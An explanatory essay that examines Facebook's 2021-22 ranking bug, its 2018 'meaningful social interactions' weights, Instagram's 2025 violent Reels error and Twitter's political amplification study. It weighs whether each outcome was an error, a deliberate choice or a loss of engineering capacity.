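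| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, counted from the defect | 2019 to October 2021 | 21 to 34 months |
| Detection, counted from the first noticeable effect | within October 2021 | under a month |
| Diagnosis and repair together | October 2021 to 11 March 2022 | 131 to 161 days |

The durations are given as ranges because the public record doesn't include every exact date. Even the longest figure for diagnosis and repair is less than five and a half months, so the "six months" reported in headlines is slightly too long.

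Nobody has published the date the engineers found the cause. Meta said "we found the root cause and quickly applied fixes", but "quickly" describes only the fixes. Even if the repair took two weeks, diagnosis would have taken at least 117 days.

The detection interval is the hardest to interpret. It looks very long if counted from 2019, but a dormant fault has no visible effect in the feed. It looks short when counted from the first noticeable effect, though that is nearly true by definition, because a noticeable effect is one people are likely to notice. Smaller effects in 2020 might have gone unnoticed.

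### Why diagnosis took so long, and what that proves

A fault that comes and goes is hard to trace. An engineer who changes a setting just before a surge fades can't tell whether the change helped or the surge was ending anyway. Rolling back the latest update was less likely to help than usual, because any version written since the defect appeared in 2019 would probably contain it too. Even after the fix, the 20 quiet days before The Verge's article would have proved little by themselves, because the surges came about once a month. The engineers' statement that they know what the bug was is better evidence that it is gone.

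Diagnosis is the most relevant of the three intervals to the capacity-loss reading. Slow detection may only mean that the company wasn't measuring the right thing, which it can start doing. A long delay after the cause is known suggests either that the repair is difficult or that the company isn't in a hurry to make it, and the latter fits the choice reading. During diagnosis, the engineers already know that something is wrong and have access to all of the code and data. If they still can't find the cause, it is most likely because they don't understand the system well enough.

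Facebook might also not have tried very hard to find the cause. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Failing to demote such posts may therefore have raised engagement, which would have given the company less reason to hurry than if the bug had emptied the feed. However, the bug was graded a level-one emergency, which is a high grade, though The Verge does not say when this happened. Its reporter also saw no sign of malicious intent. No known document shows a manager weighing the repair against its cost, which is the evidence needed to show that Facebook chose not to try harder.

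Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* concluded that Facebook's ranking is often opaque even to its own employees, which fits the months of failed diagnosis. Carpenter went further, calling the platform "an uncontrollable beast" and arguing that Facebook can't engineer its way out of the problem. That is too strong for this episode, since the engineers found a cause and fixed it, and Meta reported no further trouble. Carpenter also described the company as "unmotivated to act responsibly", which better fits the reading that Facebook made a choice. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, told The Verge that bugs in a system this size are "inevitable and understandable". He was more worried that the public would never hear of them.

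As far as outsiders can judge, the episode was an error that took an uncomfortably long time to explain. One long search could simply mean that the fault was hard to find. To show that Facebook was getting worse at diagnosing faults, someone would have to compare diagnosis times across many faults of similar severity over several years. Meta grades its incidents and presumably keeps such records, but it has not published them.

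The bug also did less damage than it might have. Facebook could still delete posts that broke its rules outright, and according to Meta, the fact-checking labels and other demotions kept working. These safeguards did not depend on the faulty part, a kind of protection Knight lacked.

### Violent videos on Instagram, February 2025

Three years later Meta reported another error, this time on Instagram, which it also owns. Around 26 February 2025, users in many countries found Reels, the app's feed of short videos, full of footage of people being beaten or killed. The Korea Times (2025) reported that some of these users had switched on a setting meant to filter out such material. The next day Meta apologised and said that it had fixed "an error that caused some users to see content" that it should not have recommended. Meta would not say what had caused the error, but denied any link to its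 decision in January to loosen its moderation, according to *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* (Duffy, 2025).

The whole episode lasted a day or two from the first complaints, compared with more than four months at Facebook. The shorter duration is not evidence of better diagnosis. The sudden onset would have made the fault easier to spot, and Meta, which never claimed to have found a root cause, could have ended the surge by restoring an earlier version without understanding what had caused it.

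In a later CBS News investigation, Matthew Furman, a student who runs more than 40 pages of graphic videos, said that his posts from months earlier suddenly went viral that day and that he gained about 200,000 followers. If the videos were old, the change was probably in what Instagram recommended, not in what people uploaded. Furman's conclusion that Instagram had "changed their algorithm" is a guess.

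The investigation also suggests that "error" is a matter of degree. Users told CBS News that Instagram had shown them horrific violence both before and after 26 February, although Meta's stated policy is not to recommend violent content. Instagram was suggesting more than 300 accounts to users even though it had earlier flagged posts on them as sensitive. Under its rules, such posts only "may not be eligible for recommendations", so it is hard to call this a departure from the specification. TikTok has a stricter rule and deletes videos of fatal shootings that Instagram keeps behind a warning. When CBS News ran the same 30 or so searches on both apps, it found 116 accounts of this sort on Instagram, with 4.4 million followers in total, and 40 on TikTok, with 132,000. Part of the difference that remained after Meta's February repair follows from the rule Meta chose.

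### When the owner rewrites the rule

A company can also change its rules so that what was once a bug no longer counts as one. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* include a log of changes to the guidelines. In July 2025 Meta removed fourteen of them and gave a reason for only one removal. One of the fourteen covered content from repeat violators of Meta's policies. If Meta also stopped demoting that content, a jump in its views would have counted as a bug in 2022 but would now be how the feed is meant to work.

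The public list also does not always match the one the software follows. In October 2024 Meta recorded that it had not used its demotion for fake accounts since 2022, and admitted that the log had omitted this. In the meantime, an outsider who noticed the feed spreading posts from fake accounts could reasonably have reported a bug. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* adds that the strength of a demotion can vary with the poster's record, the software's confidence in its prediction and the region, and that Meta may adjust it during a critical event. An outside researcher who sees a flagged post spread widely therefore has to rule out all of these explanations before suspecting a fault, and only Meta has the records needed to do so.

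## A stand-in measure that missed its purpose: Facebook's 2018 feed change

Unlike the ranking bug of 2021–22, Facebook's best-known feed change, in January 2018, did what its engineers had specified. It favoured posts that got people talking, and many of those posts were quarrels.

### How a measure comes apart from its purpose

Owners choose a proxy, or stand-in measure, because it seems to rise and fall with their real goal. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that such links tend to break when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

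Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose the people of a town publish 1,000 posts in a day, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 are quarrels. The ordinary posts get up to 30 comments each, with better conversations getting more, and the quarrels get between 20 and 100. Across all the posts, the number of comments is a decent guide to good conversation. But the 40 posts with the most comments are all quarrels, and a feed mostly shows people the top of the list. Predicting comments more accurately would not help, because the model would find the quarrels more reliably.

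People also change their behavior in response to the target. Once publishers learn that comments bring readers, some will write posts to provoke comments, and the 50 quarrels become 200. YouTube's uploaders did something similar with lurid thumbnails, and some makers of children's videos later went much further.

### Why Facebook changed its feed

Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, publicly explained the change. Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and rank those posts higher in the feed. His examples were a friend asking for advice, a friend planning a trip, and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He presented the change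 as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

The company had another motive that it publicised less. According to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017. Posts that people wrote themselves, such as a paragraph about the death of a dog, had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had reversed this. The company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives are compatible because, as an employee pointed out in an internal training video, people may well leave a service that is bad for them.

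Facebook designed its 2018 feed change to reverse a decline in interaction that nobody at the company could explain. Mother Jones (2020), a magazine with its own grievance about the change, blamed the decline on more than a year of toxic political argument. Facebook's teams suspected that video and other professional content had crowded out ordinary people's posts. But one of the company's data scientists wrote in 2020 that they "never really figured out why metrics declined".

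### A formula in little over a month

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from thousands of pages of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to the SEC and Congress in 2021. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, describes one of these documents, a note from December 2017. Its writers asked how, "in a little over one month", they could use "rigorous research and science" to decide what a like or a comment was worth.

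The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. People cared more about who responded than about how they responded. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The team also studied experiments in which Facebook gave some people's posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many further posts those people would write. The weights reflected both what people found meaningful and what kept them posting, which may not be the same.

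The resulting scale gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A significant comment needed at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. "What a beautiful dog, she looks so happy" and "You people are ruining this lovely town" would both earn 30 points. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

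Jenna Burrell, director of research at the non-profit Data & Society, told CNN that the surveys looked quite limited because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook replied that it had done a "significant amount" of research and had tested the scale three times on a subset of users, at different strengths, before the launch. Such tests could have shown whether users were seeing more quarrels over existing posts. They were much less likely to show how publishers would respond, since a publisher has little reason to change its posts when only a small part of its audience has the new feed.

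### Scoring two posts

Suppose a woman posts a photo of her new puppy, and a local page asks whether the town should ban dogs from the park. The figures below are invented. They assume that every interaction is between friends and has a multiplier of 1.

| Action | Points each | Puppy photo | Park ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 60 likes = 60 | 15 likes = 15 |
| Reaction emojis | 5 | 10 "love" = 50 | 20 "angry" = 100 |
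| Reshares without text | 5 | none | 6 reshares = 30 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 comments = 120 | 25 comments = 750 |
| Total | | 230 | 895 |

The park post scores almost four times as many points as the puppy post, although it received fewer responses (66 against 74). Even if everyone arguing about the park were strangers to one another, the multipliers would only reduce its score to about 269 points, still ahead of the puppy post.

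People who commented to express dissatisfaction did not know that the algorithm counted their comments as meaningful engagement and would show them similar posts, according to CBS News's account of the documents. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation, that Zuckerberg once publicly told a user to use the angry reaction to signal dislike.

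Facebook used MSI both to rank posts and to measure success. Nobody has reacted to a new post yet, so the ranking relies on predicted reactions, as X's does. Hagey and Horwitz describe the 1, 5 and 30 points as a system for measuring success, while Merrill and Oremus describe the fivefold weight on emojis as part of the ranking. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook note, uses MSI in both senses. It describes a plan to remove one MSI model from the ranking, and lists MSI among the "core growth metrics" for checking whether the experiment does any damage.

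This double use made the feed harder to fix. If a team found a way to show people fewer quarrels, the loss of angry comments would lower MSI, and the change would look like a failure by the company's own measure.

### What Facebook expected and what it did not

Mosseri had warned that Pages, the accounts of publishers and businesses, might lose readers. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% from the previous six months, ABC News's fell 12% and Breitbart's fell 46%. Topix, a site known for its local forums, lost 53%.

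Zuckerberg's forecast that people would spend less time on Facebook is harder to check. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved, according to tests in August 2018. But according to an internal note from November 2019 cited by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds during 2018. The two accounts may refer to different measures, such as time on the whole platform and time in the feed.

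Facebook also expected people to game the new feed. Mosseri promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Yet until autumn 2020, a comment containing only a full stop, a common trick for raising a post's position, counted 15 times as much as a like.

Some employees suspected the larger problem. One wrote that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait by accident, and a colleague answered, "It's possible." Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the Washington Post's account and retells the events from the side of the engineers, who had been given five new emojis and had to give them some weight. The objection is fair for 2017, when the staff had a suspicion but no data. No published document shows anyone predicting that publishers and political parties would change what they wrote.

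Facebook responded faster to another effect it had not expected. In April 2018 its staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries where the feed used a different mix, with less reliance on MSI and more video. Facebook took about five months to respond to this loss of daily users, but more than two years to make its first major repair aimed at false and divisive posts.

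### Complaints from publishers, users and parties

In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the feed rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed article, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about self-care and animals struggled to get attention. He said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

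BuzzFeed had lost traffic and obviously stood to gain from another change to the feed. But that November, Facebook's researchers checked its claim and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. Their memo compared the feed to fast food, which sells well until customers connect it with obesity. The correlation doesn't show that the 2018 change created the pattern, but the memo does show that Facebook had detected the problem within a year of the launch.

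Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. This is better evidence than any count of comments, because Facebook was asking people directly about what the change was supposed to improve. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes how the company later asked people which posts were worth their time, so that it could show them more posts of that kind.

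The best-known complaint came from Poland. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, about attacks on opponents, and from Taiwan and India.

The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that campaigns negatively may have reason to blame Facebook. Findings by Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender, described in a Washington Post report that Stars and Stripes (2021) republished, only partly support it. He found that negative posts by the major Polish parties were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition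 party, seems to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski studied only official pages, and much of the nastier campaigning happened elsewhere. His findings suggest that what was widely shared changed more clearly than what the parties posted.

American politics was also getting angrier independently of the feed change. Pew Research Center (2018) found that people were increasingly responding to posts by members of Congress with angry reactions. Its report came out in July 2018, only six months after Facebook changed the feed, so much of the increase had probably happened before the change. The following March, Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that engagement in early 2019 was 50% higher than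 in 2018, and that "angry" was the most common reaction to political content. Nieman Lab cautioned that this content might have risen even without the algorithm.

### Cutting the points for anger

Facebook's staff began to adjust the weights within months. According to Merrill and Oremus, they cut every reaction emoji from five points to four in 2018. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on posts with misinformation, toxic political content or false health claims. Some employees proposed giving anger fewer points than other emotions, but others objected that anger is a core human emotion and that posts that provoke it may be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. The company kept all the emotions equal until 2020, when it cut them to 1.5 points. By 1 October that year "angry" earned nothing, while "love" and "sad" earned two.

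After the change, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Activity held steady partly because people rarely clicked "angry". They did so 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. Even at the original five points, anger would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. Those points still affected what users saw because they were concentrated on bad posts.

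But the new weights would not have changed the order of the two invented posts. With "love" at two points, "angry" at zero and the rest unchanged, the puppy photo scores 200 and the park post 795. The park post still scores about four times as high because nearly all of its points come from comments.

Facebook could also demote posts it judged harmful, but some scored so high that demotion had little effect. An average post scored a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. Halving a score of a billion leaves 500 million, which is still enough for the top of the feed. Live videos had a similar problem. To encourage people to use them, Facebook gave them a weight of up to 600, which it capped at 60 only after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. These repeated problems make it less likely that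 the 2018 weights were an isolated mistake.

### The fix that Facebook did not extend

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". When deciding whether to show someone a post, the software estimated both what that person would do and how many comments and shares the post would collect as it was reshared from person to person. A post could rank high in a user's feed even if she was unlikely to comment on it, as long as the software predicted that she would reshare it and that her friends' friends would argue about it. Researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, so downstream MSI favoured such posts.

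In early tests, reducing the downstream term for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. The change depended on software to recognise these posts. According to the *Big Levers* note, the civic classifier missed many civic posts in the countries where Facebook most feared violence. The note therefore set out a plan for a one-month trial in most of those countries, in which some users would get a feed that didn't use the downstream term for any post.

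In April 2020 Facebook's Anna Stepanov briefed Zuckerberg on extending the change to other kinds of posts. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues. She added that he was open to a test, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This is close to the evidence needed to read the outcome as a choice. The fix had worked in trials, staff asked the chief executive to extend it, and he refused to accept a substantial loss of engagement in return. But the parts of Stepanov's memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote don't include how much MSI Facebook would have lost, and the trials on civic and health posts could not show how much good the fix would do on other kinds of posts. The memo is also her account of what he said.

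On a more generous interpretation, Zuckerberg may still have believed that MSI measured conversations between friends and family, as intended, and that a fall in MSI meant fewer of them. A change to all posts would also have held back some good ones, since notices about lost children and appeals for blood donors spread through reshares too. But by April 2020 Facebook already had its 2018 user surveys, the memo on negative comments and the reports from European parties, all of which indicated that MSI was a poor guide to what people valued. Stepanov was also briefing Zuckerberg on false and divisive content, so he knew what the existing formula was spreading. The company had just as much reason to doubt that the trade-off would be large, though its best evidence, the painless removal of points for anger, came only that autumn.

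The case for lost capacity is weaker here than in the ranking bug. Facebook's engineers had identified a specific part of the formula, could remove it, and could measure the result, but they had not foreseen the effects of the change. James Barnes, a former employee, blamed this on the complexity of the platform, and the Polish and BuzzFeed complaints fit his explanation. So although the launch looks like an error, the decision two years later looks much more like a choice.

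### Meta's defence

Meta replied mainly that critics blamed it for too much. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokespeople said, adding that some partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. They argued that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarisation, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook is popular, and it isn't. This is a good answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but it doesn't address the narrower claim by the company's own researchers that the feed rewarded outrage.

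Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to suggest that Facebook pushes angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads next to it. The fast-food memo partly supports him, since its author also thought outrage was bad for the business in the long run. But Facebook sells advertisers its users' attention, so it could dislike angry posts and still be unwilling to lose the activity they brought. Stepanov's memo shows that Zuckerberg was reluctant to give up engagement.

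Meta also said that the 2018 change was not a "sea change", because the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account, and that it kept refining the formula. Both statements are true but incomplete. The refinements to the angry reaction took more than two years.

### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta's researchers together ran the most direct test of whether Facebook's ranking affects people's politics. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months, starting in late September, and compared them with users who kept the ranked feed.

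Users given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. This is consistent with a May 2018 presentation, among the documents Gizmodo published, according to which usage drops at once wherever Facebook switches off ranking. These users also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil language on Facebook. Yet the researchers found no significant change in their political attitudes, knowledge or polarisation. Another experiment, which removed reshared posts from people's feeds, reduced the political news they saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, but also had no detectable effect on their opinions. In *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics called the algorithms "extremely influential" in what people experienced on the platforms.

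The strongest criticism is that Facebook altered the comparison group's feed during the experiment. In a 2024 comment in *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to hold back false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation in the ranked feed, so readers might wrongly conclude that the normal ranked feed shows people less misinformation than a chronological one. Michael Wagner, whom the project had engaged as an independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" because the academics depended on Meta for the data and on its staff for much of the work.

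The design also limits what we can infer about 2018. Both groups used Facebook in late 2020, when the company had already reduced the downstream term for civic posts and was removing the points for anger. The experiments changed participants' feeds, but friends, publishers and parties kept writing for the ranked feed that everyone else had. If the 2018 formula encouraged a party to attack its opponents, its attacks would have reached both groups. Three months is also a short time to change an adult's political views. The experiments are good evidence that switching one person's feed does little to change that person's opinions during one campaign, which supports Meta against its harshest critics. They leave open whether the formula changed what parties and publishers produced. In an experiment on Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts themselves and found that engagement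 ranking selected angrier posts than a chronological feed did.

### Later studies and the demotion of politics

Two recent studies follow Facebook over much longer periods. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) asked 1,115 Americans to share the lists of public pages and groups they followed, then collected 193 million posts published from 2012 to 2023 in a sample of those pages and groups. They trained a statistical model on the years before the 2018 change, used it to forecast what would have happened without the change, and compared the forecast with what happened.

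The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast after one year and 22.1% higher after four. These increases are relative, so a share that would have been 18% became about 21% after one year and 22% after four. The number of political posts barely changed, so the share rose mainly because there were fewer non-political posts. If 18 of every 100 posts were political, the number of other posts would have to fall by about 16% to produce the first year's rise. Zaman and colleagues suggest that the feed change filtered out non-political posts that drew little engagement, while political posts remained because people argue about them.

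That explanation is plausible, but their data can't confirm it. They counted the posts that pages and groups published, not the posts that Facebook showed to people, so they could not observe the ranking directly. Pages about cooking or gardening may have lost readers and stopped posting, which would be consistent with Mosseri's warning. The forecasting method also attributes to the feed change any later influences that the model did not account for. The study finds that an earlier change, in June 2016, raised the political share only after two years, when the 2018 change was already in force, so part of the effect attributed to one change may belong to the other.

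Facebook began demoting political content in early 2021. That August, nearly a year and a half after Stepanov's briefing, it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told the Wall Street Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits, a conclusion the company's researchers had reached in 2018.

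Zaman and colleagues find that the 2021 demotion had almost no effect. The number of political posts fell by about half a percent, and their share did not change. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) find a very large effect in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. They collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and used reactions as a stand-in for views, after checking the two against each other. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news fell by about 78%, a much larger change than any in 2018 or 2020, while reactions to posts by 21 shops, sports leagues and other non-news pages rose by 78%.

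The two results are compatible, because the first study counts what publishers posted and the second estimates what people saw. News organisations kept posting, and some posted more, but to a much smaller audience. Reactions to low-quality outlets fell most, but reactions to reliable ones fell too, so the demotion did not affect outrage alone. Facebook had reduced the harm of its measure partly by showing people less civic content of every kind. In January 2025 Meta ended the demotion, and reactions to news rose again, especially to the low-quality outlets.

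## An effect measured but not explained: political amplification on Twitter

Facebook's data scientists could identify the part of the formula that spread quarrels and test a feed without it. In 2021, Twitter's researchers had measured a political skew in their company's feed with unusual care, but they didn't know what caused it.

Explaining an effect takes different evidence from showing that it exists. A water meter can show that one house uses twice as much water as the house next door, but not whether the cause is a leak that needs a plumber or just a large family. Similarly, a company that has measured an effect of its algorithm without finding the cause can't tell which repair is right, or whether to make one at all.

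### Four years with a control group

Twitter could measure the effect because it had kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed since June 2016. Huszár and colleagues compared them with a random 4% sample of users who had the ranked feed. In the second quarter of 2020, the two groups included about 9.3 million of the 186 million people who used Twitter daily, with nearly 2 million of them in the chronological group.

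The researchers followed posts by members of national legislatures in countries with at least 100,000 control-group accounts and good public lists of legislators on Twitter. They excluded Turkey because they could find accounts for only 110 of its 600 legislators. That left 3,634 legislators' accounts in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. The researchers counted how many people in each group saw the legislators' posts from 1 April to 15 August 2020. They treated a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

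Twitter had created the control group to check whether ranking was good for its business. The researchers began planning their study in November 2019 and prioritized politics in June 2020. They describe their results as the first systematic measurements of political amplification. So Twitter may have run a politically uneven feed for up to four years before anyone there measured it, although it had the necessary data from the beginning. Twitter apparently did not monitor reach by political party, whereas Facebook's engineers noticed the ranking fault quickly in 2021 because it disturbed figures they already monitored.

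### The amplification ratio

The study's main measure is the amplification ratio, which shows how much more often a set of posts is seen in a ranked feed than in a chronological one. For each day and country, the researchers calculated:

amplification = ((ranked-feed users who saw a post + 1) ÷ (4 × control users who saw a post + 4) − 1) × 100%

The 4 adjusts for the ranked-feed sample being four times as large as the control group. The small added numbers prevent division by zero when nobody in the control group saw anything.

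Suppose 2,000 control users in a country see at least one post by a given party on a given day. If ranking made no difference, about 8,000 people in the ranked-feed sample would too. If 16,000 do, the formula gives 16,001 ÷ 8,004 − 1, or 99.9%, so ranking has roughly doubled the party's reach. A result of 0% would mean equal reach, and −50% would mean half.

The added numbers barely change the result for a party, but they can noticeably change it for an obscure politician. If 10 control users and 40 ranked-feed users see his posts, the posts have reached the same share of each group, but the formula gives an amplification of −6.8%.

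The ratio also leaves out how large a party's audience is. A party with a ratio of 43% may reach far more people than a party with 167%, if it started with more followers.

### What the researchers found

Ranking raised the reach of every party studied, in some cases to more than three times its reach in the chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues compared the largest mainstream left-wing and right-wing parties in each country, except in France, where the governing party was centrist and they compared the Socialists with the Republicans. The right-wing party gained more in six of the seven countries. In Germany the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

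The gap was widest in Canada, where the ratio was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. If 10% of Canadian users with the chronological feed saw tweets from each party on a typical day, about 14% of those with the ranked feed would have seen tweets from the Liberals and about 27% from the Conservatives.

Some simple explanations fail. Ministers in both parliaments attract a lot of attention, but the results stayed much the same when the researchers left senior government figures out. Ranking also didn't consistently help the party in power, since the Conservatives were in government in Britain but in opposition in Canada.

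Parties such as VOX in Spain, the AfD and Die Linke in Germany, and the National Rally in France generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. This also went against a common belief that ranking favours extremes.

A second analysis covered about 100 million posts that linked to articles by news outlets with an American audience. The researchers sorted the outlets by political leaning, using ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. With the AllSides ratings, strongly partisan outlets gained more amplification than centrist ones, and the right gained marginally more than the left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the main difference was that the partisan left gained less than the rest, at 10.5%. The two organisations disagree most about left-leaning outlets, so part of this result depends on who does the rating. These gains were far smaller than those for politicians.

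### How parties can differ when their politicians do not

But when the researchers calculated a ratio for each politician separately, they found no significant link between ratio and party in the countries where they tested for one. Ranking raised some politicians' reach by up to 400% and lowered that of others.

The two findings are compatible because the audiences of politicians in the same party overlap. A party's reach counts each user once, no matter how many of its politicians that user sees. Suppose two parties, North and South, have two politicians each, and the chronological and ranked groups are the same size.

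| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed: users who see each politician | 100 | 100 |
| Chronological feed: users who see both | 50 | 0 |
| Chronological feed: party's reach | 150 | 200 |
| Ranked feed: users who see each politician | 200 | 200 |
| Ranked feed: users who see both | 0 | 100 |
| Ranked feed: party's reach | 400 | 300 |
| Each politician's amplification | 100% | 100% |
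| Party's amplification | 167% | 50% |

All four politicians double their audience. North's politicians used to reach many of the same people and now reach different ones, while South's politicians now share half of their audience. North's combined audience therefore grows much more than South's, even though each politician's own audience grows by the same factor.

The individual ratios are more useful for judging whether Twitter is holding back members of a party, while the party ratio is better for judging how likely voters are to come across the party at all. The party ratio also gives more weight to a few very active politicians with large audiences. The individual test found no evidence of a link, but politicians within each party varied so much that a modest difference between parties would be hard to detect.

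### Twitter's statement

The authors did not claim to have isolated the effect of ranking. Posts that spread from one group to the other probably hid some of the effect. The ranked feed also changed over the years, and Twitter had used comparisons with the control group to improve it, so the control group had helped shape the system it was now being used to evaluate. Control users also still received algorithmic suggestions elsewhere on Twitter, such as in search, trends and "Who to follow". The authors mentioned research on how parties use Twitter differently as a possible explanation, but they left the cause to further study.

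When Twitter released the results, it wrote that it had identified what was happening but that why was "a significantly more difficult question to answer", because the pattern comes from people and the platform interacting. It argued that all ranking amplifies something, so amplification is a problem only if some people get preferential treatment because of the algorithm's design rather than the way people use it. The company would need to find the root cause before it could decide "what, if any, changes are required".

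This difference between the leak and the large family is harder to draw inside a recommender system. Suppose Conservative supporters reply to posts more often than Liberal supporters, and the formula gives replies a high weight. The gap then depends on both the users' behaviour and the company's weight, and removing either would close it. Because the company chose the weight, it can't attribute the whole effect to its users.

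Twitter could have looked for the cause by testing parts of the system separately. One random group of users could have received a ranked feed without posts from strangers, and another a ranked feed in which replies earned no points. If the gap in amplification between two parties had shrunk from 120 percentage points to 20 in the first group and stayed the same in the second, posts from strangers would have been the main cause. Twitter is not known to have published such a test. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, a year after it released the study.

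There is little sign that Twitter was hiding the explanation. Its public policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams all had to approve the paper, and according to the paper, none of them asked for changes. Twitter could have protected itself by refusing to publish a finding that both left and right could use against it.

The error reading doesn't fit this case well, because nobody had specified that the feed should give parties equal gains, so the skew didn't violate the software's specification. The choice reading lacks evidence, because no known document shows Twitter rejecting a repair. The capacity-loss reading has some support, because Twitter's staff had difficulty explaining the skew even though they had the code, the data and a large control group. But they had only begun to ask the question, and failing at a first attempt doesn't show that Twitter would have done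 better in 2016.

### Anger as a possible cause

Outside researchers have since tested some of the possible causes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that each person's ranked feed would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each post came from.

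Posts in the ranked feed were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other side than posts in the chronological feed. The increase was largest for anger, at 0.47 standard deviations for all posts and 0.75 for political posts. A standard deviation here measures how much posts in the chronological feed typically differ from each other. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts in the ranked feed.

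Overall, participants slightly preferred the posts in the ranked feed, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Earlier tests at Twitter had found that ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so the feed increased engagement while showing people political posts they said they did not want. Facebook's 2018 weights had produced a similar mismatch.

The researchers also ranked the same posts by whether users said they wanted to see them. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed posts from the other side and posts that attacked the user's own side. Hostility towards the user's opponents remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and a platform with thousands might find civil posts by opponents that people would accept.

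These findings suggest how a feed could favour one party without any rule about parties. The ranking favours anger, so a party whose politicians post more angrily will gain more. That could explain the skew only if the right posted more angrily than the left, and the participants' answers about anger do not show whether it did.

### Comparing similar accounts

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, studied this question with the same data. They matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one and counted how many of these 376 people saw each account in each feed. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked feed and left-leaning accounts fewer, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.

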